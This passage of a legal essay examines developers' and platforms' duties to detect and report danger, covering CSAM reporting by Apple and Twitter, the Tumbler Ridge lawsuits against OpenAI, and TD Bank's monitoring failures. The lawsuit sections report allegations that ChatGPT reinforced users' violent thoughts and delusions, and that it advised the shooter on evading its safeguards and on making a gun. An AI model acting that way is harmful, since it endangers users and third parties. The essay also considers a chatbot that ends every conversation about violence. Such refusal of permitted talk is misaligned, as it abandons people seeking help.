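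This does not rule out every duty to look. A law could require developers to detect dangerous users and stop serving them, but let developers decide whether to call the police. Its purpose would be closer to that of the railroad tests. Courts could also hold developers liable for negligence if they monitor carelessly, without prescribing any particular search. Either approach could fail, because a defendant could argue that the threat of huge damages left the developer with no real choice. State laws face other obstacles too. In July 2026 a court blocked a Texas law that required social media platforms to monitor and filter content, over a dissent by Judge James Ho (Calvert, 2026, *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*).

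### Apple's 267 reports

West Virginia Attorney General JB McCuskey has publicized the gap between the companies' report counts for 2023. Google filed 1.47 million reports, about 5,500 times as many as Apple. Meta filed more than 30.6 million, roughly 85 per cent of all reports NCMEC received that year.

These figures are a weaker measure of how much CSAM is on each service than they seem. Fox News' *West Virginia sues Apple* points out that Meta and Google run huge social media platforms and Apple does not. People post publicly on those platforms and can share the same picture thousands of times. NCMEC knows of one child whose images have appeared in its submissions more than 1.3 million times. A photo backed up to a private iCloud account may never be shared, so other users may never see it and complain.

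But these differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Google also stores private files, and if only one in a hundred of its reports came from private storage, that would still be 14,700 reports, 55 times Apple's total. Much of the gap more likely exists because Google scans for known images and Apple does not scan iCloud photos. Section 2258A permits both choices.

In August 2021, Apple announced software that would check each photo against hashes of known CSAM as a person's phone uploaded it to iCloud. Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could press Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan the following month and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy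 and child safety, argued that scanning everyone's private storage would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance. The Washington Stand notes that Apple did introduce Communication Safety, a feature that blurs nude images sent to or from a child's device.

McCuskey, who calls the privacy argument a guise, sued Apple in a West Virginia state court in February 2026. His office says Apple described itself internally as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". Even if an employee wrote this and meant it, the remark shows only general knowledge, and Section 2258A requires a report only about particular facts. The state therefore relies mainly on claims that don't require Apple to have known about any particular image. It alleges that iCloud is defectively designed and a public nuisance, and that Apple was negligent and misled consumers. It wants damages and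 a court order making Apple install effective detection tools. If the state wins, it will in effect have created a duty to look for these images.

Apple tried to move the case to federal court. It argued that by reporting CSAM to NCMEC it was "acting under" a federal officer, because the government would otherwise have to collect the evidence itself. Judge Robert Chambers rejected this argument on July 7, 2026, and sent the case back to state court. He held that Apple was only obeying a regulation, and that Section 2258A "carefully avoids delegating government authority" by disclaiming any duty to search. Apple's argument could have helped people charged with possessing CSAM, who want courts to treat providers as government agents. The legal tests are different, but the ruling gives prosecutors another reason to argue that providers act as private parties when they report.

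The same problem could return if the state wins and a judge orders Apple to scan, because a defendant whose photos Apple finds could then argue that the search was the government's. The case is still far from that point, since Chambers decided only which court should hear it. At Apple's request, he delayed sending it back until July 17.

Apple may also argue that Section 230 bars the state's claims. That defense defeated a $32.8 billion class action by victims whose images people had stored on iCloud (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). The California judge who dismissed that suit in July said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*.

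### What AI developers report

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 470 times as many as Apple filed in all of 2023. This suggests that a developer with no duty to search may still search a great deal. The number of reports does not show how many of OpenAI's users are offenders, because one person can generate many reports and some reports may be mistaken.

In her 2025 Senate testimony, *Ending the Scourge*, NCMEC's chief executive, Michelle DeLaune, said that it received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Such reports come from several kinds of activity. Some users upload known abuse images and ask for altered versions, or upload an ordinary photo of a child and ask a tool to remove the clothes. Others type a description of a new image, ask for advice on how to abuse a child, or get a chatbot to play a child in a sexual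 conversation.

Federal law defines child pornography as visual material, so an uploaded abuse image plainly triggers the duty to report under Section 2258A once the developer knows about it. A sexual role-play in text, with no real child involved, probably does not. If a user asks for messages to lure a particular 12-year-old into sex and a reviewer reads the request, the developer probably has to report an apparent attempt at enticement. Section 2258A does not apply to a user who is planning to burn down a warehouse, so whether to report him depends on the developer's own policy and any other law that applies.

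Some reports do not concern users. Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. According to Pfefferkorn's account of later reporting by Bloomberg, they came from Amazon's checks of its model training data. None of the images was AI-generated, and many were not CSAM. A spokesperson said Amazon believed it had over-reported "to avoid accidentally missing something".

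Amazon behaved much as Pfefferkorn would predict of a company that searches for abuse images and faces no penalty for false alarms. NCMEC's staff then have to separate real cases from mistakes. They also receive incomplete reports. More than 8 per cent of those that platforms filed in 2024 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offense had occurred.

### The video that Twitter reviewed

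A suit against Twitter, now X, is the strongest test of what a company owes once it knows it is hosting such images. A trafficker posing as a classmate on Snapchat persuaded two boys, one of them 13, to send nude pictures, then blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter. According to the boys' suit, one of them reported it and sent identification, and his mother complained too. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts, found no violation of its policies and would do nothing. By then the posts had been viewed more than 150,000 times. Twitter removed them and reported them to NCMEC nine days after the first complaint, after the Department of Homeland Security prompted it to act.

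When the Ninth Circuit ruled on the case in August 2025, Judge Danielle Forrest explained in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025) that Twitter's review showed it knew what the videos were. But Section 230 still protected Twitter from the claim that it had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, because it could avoid the benefit only by taking the posts down, and deciding what to take down is a publisher's job. An exception for trafficking did not apply because leaving the videos up did not amount to taking part in the crime. The court had already dismissed a claim that Twitter had unlawfully possessed and distributed the images.

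Two claims survived: that Twitter had made it too hard for users to report CSAM, and that it had broken Section 2258A by not reporting promptly to NCMEC. Section 230 did not bar the second claim because Twitter could have filed a report without monitoring anyone or removing anything.

This part of the ruling gives companies a reason to leave complaints unread. The boys argued that Twitter's duty to report began once it had reviewed the posts that people flagged, not that it had to review those posts or search its platform. If nobody at Twitter had opened the complaint, actual knowledge would have been much harder to prove. The boys could then have tried to show willful blindness, since a boy who identifies himself in an abuse video gives a company strong grounds for suspicion. The court did not have to decide whether willful blindness would be enough under Section 2258A.

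The boys asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and NCMEC filed a brief supporting them. It argued that Section 230 was never meant to protect a company that knowingly possesses and distributes CSAM, and that companies cooperate less when they face no consequences. In 2024, NCMEC sent platforms more than 89,000 notices about apparent child exploitation on their services. About 73 per cent of its CSAM notices led to removal, but around 40 per cent of the companies that received them left at least some of the material up for the full 12 days that NCMEC checks. Of the CSAM notices it sent to X, 72 per cent concerned content that other companies had reported but X had not.

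NCMEC also argued that legal duties change behavior. In 2024, Congress required companies to report trafficking and enticement. Enticement reports rose from 186,000 in 2023 to 1.4 million in 2025, and trafficking reports rose from about 17,000 to more than 113,000. The new duty probably accounts for part of this, because companies had to start reporting things they already knew about. But DeLaune's testimony shows that enticement reports had already risen from 80,000 to 186,000 in the year before the change, so either the crime or companies' efforts to detect it were growing too. The figures are better evidence that a duty to report makes companies report what they know than that it makes them search for more.

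On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). This leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it. The two surviving claims can continue, although the boys' lawyers had warned that the federal trial court would probably decline to hear them because they rest on state law.

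### Adding recklessness

Congress could also change the state of mind that victims have to prove. The U.S. Senate's *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025), a bill backed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would create a new crime of promoting or facilitating child exploitation and a new right for victims to sue. As introduced, the bill would let victims sue providers that acted recklessly, not only those that acted knowingly or intentionally.

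Under a recklessness standard, Twitter would have had less to gain by leaving the boy's complaint unread. A jury could find that it was aware of a serious risk and carried on, even if nobody had watched the video. But recklessness still depends on what the company knew of, and its own flags are good evidence of that. A provider with 10,000 unreviewed matches would be easier to sue than one that had never run a scan, unless the court treated the decision not to scan as reckless in itself. If courts did, most providers would have to scan, and criminal defendants would argue that Congress had forced the providers to do so.

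## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: accounts that were flagged and not reported

American law requires online services to report the child abuse images they know about, but no federal statute requires an AI developer to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting. People from the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge are asking a federal court in San Francisco to rule that negligence law imposes such a duty. Eight months before an attack on the town's school, OpenAI flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account but decided not to call the police.

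### What OpenAI accepts and what it disputes

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

OpenAI accepts the basic facts of what it did before the shooting. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and the company banned it. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered alerting the police but did not. The company said her activity fell short of its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also said that referring users too often could cause "distress"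 to a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm leading the victims' case. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not telling the police about the first account.

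The first suit came in March, when the mother of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, sued OpenAI in British Columbia. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* quotes her claim that OpenAI had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning". In April, seven victims' families, including Gebala's, sued OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

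The main factual dispute is about who decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. They blame the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and say Altman ratified the decision. They make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant.

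Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes his statement at length. In the quoted parts, he denies the plaintiffs' account of who decided and why, but does not address whether the investigators wanted to call the police.

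The dispute has little bearing on what OpenAI knew, because the law treats the company as knowing whatever its investigators read at work. If one team read the conversations, the families don't need the collective knowledge doctrine. The dispute matters more for damages, because in California a plaintiff can win punitive damages from a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorized it or ratified it. An error of judgment by a mid-level reviewer would not be enough.

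If investigators did recommend calling the police, their recommendation is more damaging to OpenAI than the flag, because it shows that trained people thought the danger was real. Another developer might respond by telling its investigators to stop writing recommendations down. That would make its reviews worse without changing what the company legally knows.

### Whether the cases belong in British Columbia

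OpenAI first responded in court by arguing that the cases belong in Canada. American judges can dismiss a suit they have the power to hear if a foreign court would be much more suitable. In a September 2 motion, OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental health workers, school officials and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, beyond a California court's power to compel them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). By September 18, OpenAI had filed dozens of such motions. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there.

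The argument is reasonable for one part of the case. The families must show that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, and the witnesses on that question are Canadian. The RCMP has said that officers had visited the shooter's family home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A jury could conclude that the police would have acted on a warning about someone they already knew, or that they would have done no more than before.

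California is the better place for the rest of the case because OpenAI's investigators and executives made the decision in June 2025, and the company's headquarters are in San Francisco. British Columbia also weakened the argument that respect for its interests requires a British Columbian court when it filed its own suit in California on September 21. In that suit, the province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

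The province wants OpenAI to repay its costs, including a replacement school. Lee notes in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared the suit to its litigation against opioid manufacturers. Like the families, the province says OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

Moving the cases to Canada would probably reduce what OpenAI might have to pay. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and even adjusted for inflation, the cap is far below what an American jury might award. The judge could also keep the cases but apply British Columbia's law to some of them, in which case California's precedents would be persuasive at most. Canadian courts decide whether to recognize a new duty by asking whether the parties' relationship was close enough and whether policy reasons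 weigh against it.

### The conversations become evidence

The cases were still before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in December, when she ruled on a separate dispute over whether Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, quoted in the complaints, should be public. OpenAI wanted those passages kept secret. It had already refused to give the chat history to the province, according to Sharma (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On December 3, Corley ordered the conversations made public, except for tactical advice, weapons instructions and some identifying details. The plaintiffs had asked for those redactions (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).

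OpenAI had given three reasons for secrecy: privacy, the continuing police investigation, and the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure. Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, or that the company could not consent to the disclosure itself.

Her answer on the Act also weakens an excuse that a developer might give for not reporting users, which is that privacy law prevents it. The Act is the main federal statute on stored messages, and it may not apply to chatbots. Even where it does apply, an exception allows disclosures to American authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

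Four days later, a less redacted version of another OpenAI motion became public. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the company argues that it had no legal duty to report Van Rootselaar and that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

These numbers help OpenAI answer the claim that it built a chatbot that goes along with violent users, but they weaken its claim that it had no reason to act. Refusing the same person 1,800 times is a reason to find out why she kept asking. Some of the refusals may also have come from her second account, since she was still using ChatGPT that autumn. If so, ChatGPT was repeatedly refusing someone OpenAI had already banned, and nobody noticed. Still, a model's refusal is weaker evidence of knowledge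 than a reviewer's note, because models also refuse novelists and worried parents.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

In its motion, OpenAI denies that it shares a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens a particular person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar killed her two months later, and her parents sued.

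People normally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous, or who "reasonably should have determined" it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. The duty therefore covers constructive as well as actual knowledge, so a therapist who misses the danger through inattention still has it.

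If a court used the same wording for AI developers, the duty might apply when a developer left a flag unread, or when it never flagged a conversation that its competitors' systems would have caught. A duty worded that way would not reward developers for avoiding knowledge of misuse.

California has since narrowed the therapist's duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court held that a county did not have to warn anyone when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighborhood, because he had not said which one. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also protected therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

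This rule comes close to requiring actual knowledge. It makes sense for therapists, who can't do their job without listening to their patients. But a developer can sell access to a chatbot without anyone at the company reading what users type, so the same rule would give the developer a reason not to read it. A court would also have to decide whether a user who types a threat to a chatbot has communicated it to the company.

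The comparison with therapists has other weaknesses. A therapist has professional training and has met the patient, while OpenAI's staff had text from an account and could not easily tell a plan from a fantasy. But the company had a more exact record of what the user said than most therapists keep, and it could cut off her access. Courts might also prefer a narrower comparison, such as a warehouse owner who learns that a tenant is storing explosives. The owner has specific information and some control over the tenant, even without a therapist's professional relationship.

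The families could also establish a duty without a special relationship, because someone who makes a danger worse owes ordinary care to the people it threatens. Gebala's complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (Michigan Public, 2026). The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and on making a 3D-printed gun. If the families can prove that ChatGPT's responses contributed to the attack, they can argue that OpenAI made the danger worse, rather than just failing to rescue strangers.

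### A reinstated account and 38 flags

Two other lawsuits differ in what information the company had and what it did with it. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman says her former boyfriend stalked her while ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. According to her complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, but a human reviewer reinstated it. She says she later reported him to the company.

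The reviewer's decision helps both sides. OpenAI can say that a person checked an automated flag and found it mistaken, which is a reviewer's job. Doe can say that the company knew what was in the account and restored his access. But a flag about weapons is weak evidence that a man will stalk a former girlfriend. Doe's own report was much more specific, because it named both the user and the person in danger, and she would have made it even if OpenAI had never scanned a conversation.

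In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father blames Google's chatbot, Gemini, for his son Jonathan's suicide. He alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times but the company never restricted it. Google has said that Gemini repeatedly referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline. Jonathan was the person most likely to be harmed, so the complaint is more about Google's failure to intervene than about a failure to warn someone else.

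If nobody at Google read the flags, a court would have to decide whether the company knew what its software had found. The number of flags makes the father's case stronger than a single score would, but the 38 flags are not independent evidence, because a thriller writer could trigger the same false alarm every evening for a month. The better argument is that by the tenth or twentieth flag, it would have taken Google very little effort to have someone look.

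So a developer risks a case like Doe's if it reviews its flags and one like Gavalas's if it leaves them unread. The allegations in both complaints are unproven. But a developer that reviews its flags at least has a chance to stop the user, and it can explain its decision to a jury.

### Lior's duty based on flags

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a narrow duty: developers should have to respond reasonably when their own systems have flagged a user as dangerous. She warns that a broader duty might discourage developers from monitoring. The narrow duty has a similar problem, since a developer that flagged no one would have no duty to respond. Lior replies that courts would reject willful blindness.

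Her proposal fits Tumbler Ridge well. OpenAI had already run the classifier, reviewed the results and discussed them, so a duty to act on what it found would have added only a phone call. Such a duty would also let courts avoid deciding how closely a company should watch hundreds of millions of innocent people.

Her reply about willful blindness is only partly right. It applies to a developer that gets alarming results and then turns its classifier off. But a developer that never monitored its users would not have had the strong suspicion about Van Rootselaar that *Global-Tech* requires. Courts could hold that developer liable only by deciding that reasonable care includes monitoring.

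That would be a broader duty, but it would not necessarily discourage monitoring. If developers had to warn about every alarming conversation, each flag would create legal risk, so they would have a reason to produce fewer flags. Under a duty to monitor, they would face legal risk for having no flags at all. Lior's warning therefore applies much more to a broad duty to warn than to a duty to monitor.

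### Why more warnings might not mean more safety

Even a narrow duty would require companies to predict violence, which is rare. In the earlier hypothetical, a classifier checked ten million conversations, caught 90 of 100 real plans, and flagged about 10,000 harmless conversations. Suppose reviewers then dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags and 20 per cent of the real ones. The company would report 72 people who were planning violence and about 100 who were not, and it would miss 28 plans.

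For threats to kill, that trade-off may be worthwhile. But if the law heavily punished missed plans and did not punish false reports, the company would do best to fire the reviewers and send the police all 10,090 flags. Banks already have this incentive when they report suspicious payments. The police would have to sort the flags with less information than the company has, and they would send armed officers to the homes of some of the 10,000 innocent people. OpenAI's worry about distress is a good objection to reporting every flag, though it was a weak reason not to report someone its own staff thought dangerous.

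Users might also stop confiding in chatbots, and there is some evidence for this from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that the laws increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and the states' reasons for adopting the laws may have affected the result. People may also expect less secrecy from a chatbot than from a therapist. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that more warnings always save lives.

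A developer could also protect itself by training its chatbot to end any conversation about violence. The developer would then have fewer alarming conversations to flag, but the chatbot would have fewer chances to suggest that a user get help. People who have frightening thoughts but don't intend to act on them would lose a place to talk about them.

A dangerous user can move to another product. According to OpenAI's motion, Van Rootselaar received a series of safety messages from a newer version of ChatGPT that autumn, complained that she did not like it and said she would switch to another AI tool. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's claim that her use then fell by more than 90 per cent. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but they may only have driven her to a company that monitored its users less closely. A duty that applied to every developer would reduce that problem, though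 it could not cover open-weight models run on people's own computers.

### How imminent a threat must be

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 required a risk to be both credible and imminent. The imminence requirement mattered because the shooting was eight months away. A company that waits until a threat is imminent will miss people who plan slowly, and once it bans them, it may never see the later conversations in which the threat becomes imminent. A ban without a referral can therefore leave everyone knowing less about a dangerous person than before.

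After the shooting, OpenAI said it had relaxed its criteria for referring accounts. In a February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, it said that a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. It also said that it would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. Its public description of the policy in April still used "imminent and credible" but replaced "serious physical harm" with "harm to others". The 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026 can't show how much difference the new criteria have made without comparable figures from before the change.

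In American law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using safety measures a company adopted after a disaster to prove that it was negligent before. The rule exists because companies might otherwise put off repairs. It should keep the families from arguing that OpenAI's new criteria prove the old ones were careless. They could respond that OpenAI's statement about what it would do today is an admission, not a safety measure. The rule doesn't protect the June flag, because it came before the shooting.

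In June 2025, no general Canadian law required OpenAI to report planned violence, although internet services did have to report child sexual abuse material. Federal privacy law allowed companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life. OpenAI therefore had to decide for itself whether to report Van Rootselaar. After the shooting, Solomon summoned the company to Ottawa and said he was considering all options.

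Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the law should require companies to report violent threats instead of leaving the decision to them. He told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except people who profit from the technology. Under a reporting law, investigators would know when to report a threat and would not have to persuade an executive first. But if the law, like the American rule on child abuse images, applied only to what a company actually knew about, companies would still decide whether to look.

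### If OpenAI had never scanned

Suppose OpenAI had run no classifiers and employed no investigators in June 2025, and so had never banned Van Rootselaar. The claims that would survive against it depend on what "failure to warn" means. In the *Tarasoff* sense, it means not warning the police or potential victims about a user. In product liability law, it means not telling customers that a product is dangerous. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, makes the second kind of claim. It alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, which does not depend on whether anyone flagged a particular account.

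The defective design claim is that ChatGPT itself was dangerous because of how OpenAI built it. Under California law, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective design, so the injured person does not have to prove what the company knew. OpenAI can dispute whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design, as opposed to the ideas it expressed, but that ruling does not bind a California court.

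| Claim about Tumbler Ridge | What the June flag adds | If OpenAI had never scanned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not tell the police what it knew | Evidence of actual knowledge | Fails |
| OpenAI did not tell the police what it should have known | Strong evidence of constructive knowledge | Survives only if reasonable care includes monitoring |
| OpenAI let a banned user open a second account | The reason to keep her out | Disappears, because there was no ban |
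| OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting | Evidence of knowledge, which is probably not enough | Almost certainly fails |
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively | Evidence that the danger was foreseeable | Survives |

Scanning has exposed OpenAI to the claims that have received the most attention. The aiding and abetting claim is weak even though OpenAI flagged the account, because OpenAI also banned it, and a company that bans someone is not obviously trying to help her. The Supreme Court might see the claim the same way, since it required more than knowledge and inaction in *Cox v. Sony*, although that case does not govern this claim. The claim about what OpenAI actually knew is much stronger, if the court recognizes a duty.

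The design claim would remain and might be stronger. The families' lawyers could point out that other large developers run classifiers, and argue that a chatbot without any was defective for that reason alone. OpenAI would have no ban to show the jury, though it could still count ChatGPT's refusals if it had kept the logs.

If OpenAI had kept the logs but not scanned them, the police or the families' lawyers would have obtained the conversations after the shooting, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it stored them for months without checking them for threats. A company that neither scanned nor stored conversations would avoid that question. The families would have to reconstruct the conversations from Van Rootselaar's own devices, if she had left copies there.

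OpenAI's defense in another case suggests how the flag has weakened its position in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn. The claim that it could not have known is much less believable in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's own staff had discussed whether to call the police.

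## TD Bank: a duty to monitor and protection for reports

Federal law requires American banks to monitor their customers' transactions, so a bank that has served a money launderer gains much less than OpenAI would by arguing that it could not have known. A bank that willfully fails to monitor them commits a crime even if it never identified a criminal. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the country, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy with three aims: failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering, failing to file accurate reports on cash transactions, and laundering money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, gives the details.

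### How the law makes banks look

The Bank Secrecy Act, under which the Bank of New England was also convicted, requires every bank to have written controls against money laundering, an officer in charge of them, staff training, independent testing and checks on customers. A large bank also needs automated monitoring. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in the TD Bank case describes software that compares transactions with rules, called scenarios, and produces an alert when one matches. An analyst reads the alert and decides whether to investigate further or file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police forces and other agencies search them.

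Suppose a nail salon that normally deposits $3,000 in cash a week starts depositing $40,000 and wiring it abroad the same day. If the bank has no monitoring scenario to flag this and nobody notices, the bank doesn't know about the change and would owe nothing under knowledge-triggered liability. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the missing scenario can be part of the offense. Prosecutors must still prove willfulness, but that means showing that the bank knew about the gap in its monitoring, not about the salon. The standard is lower in civil cases, where reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), its settlement with TD Bank.

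A bank might then prefer not to know about the holes either. The required independent testing makes that difficult, and so do regular examinations by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

If the software does flag the salon, the bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" covers constructive knowledge, so the bank gains little by leaving the alert unread. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts that call for a report.

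The bank must not tell the salon about the report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. The secrecy also protects the bank in court. If someone defrauded by the salon's owner sues the bank and demands the report, the bank must refuse. The victim can still ask for the account records, because the secrecy does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents.

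Finally, the Act gives banks immunity from private lawsuits over their reports. The salon's owner cannot sue the bank for defamation if the extra cash turns out to be an inheritance. The Eleventh Circuit read a good-faith requirement into this immunity in 1997, but the First Circuit rejected one in 2003. The government can still punish a bank for keeping a customer it has reported, or for monitoring badly.

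Under these rules, a bank that monitors and reports is usually safer than one that does neither, but only if somebody notices when a bank stops monitoring.

### What TD Bank left unmonitored

TD Bank had a compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software. But from about 2011 the software did not screen electronic payments between American banks, most checks, or transfers between accounts at TD Bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank failed to monitor 92 per cent of its transactions by number and 74 per cent by value. According to the facts it admitted in its plea, that came to 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, some of them low-risk.

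The main reason was cost. Executives expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 per cent. Reading alerts is a large part of the cost of monitoring, so the bank kept the number of alerts down. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine. When staff reviewed the monitoring of high-risk countries, executives approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". According to FinCEN, managers called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

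The bank also reduced warnings from its own employees. A launderer named Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through its branches, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day, and gave staff over $57,000 in gift cards. Some employees sent internal referrals about the accounts he used. The team that read the referrals was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches to stop sending them about particular customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. In February 2021, when a branch employee asked how one day's transactions were not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

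In Sze's case, the bank could hardly plead ignorance under any rule, because its employees' knowledge counted as its own. A second network, which posed as a jewelry business, is a clearer example of what the duty to monitor adds. It deposited $122 million in cash in one account without setting off any automated alerts. The bank had switched off its monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust it, and left it off for over a decade. With the scenario running, the account would have produced about 161 alerts. Prosecutors used the missing alerts as evidence of the crime, but the same absence of alerts would have helped the bank's defense if its liability had depended on what it knew.

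In a third scheme, five employees helped launderers withdraw about $39 million through cash machines in Colombia, often in return for bribes. Together, the three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. After staff decided to close suspicious accounts, delays let the customers conduct another $5.16 billion in transactions.

TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty, its largest ever against a bank. Penalties across all agencies totaled about $3.1 billion, according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024). The OCC also capped the bank's American assets, which might damage the bank's value more than the fines, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

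Skimping on compliance was less clearly a bad bet when the bank made it. The $3.1 billion penalty comes to $310 million a year over the ten years covered by the plea. If executives had seen a one-in-four chance that the government would ever act, the expected penalty would have been about $78 million a year, and saving more than that on compliance would have looked worthwhile. They also had reason to expect leniency, because in 2013 the OCC and FinCEN had fined the bank only $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected to a Ponzi scheme.

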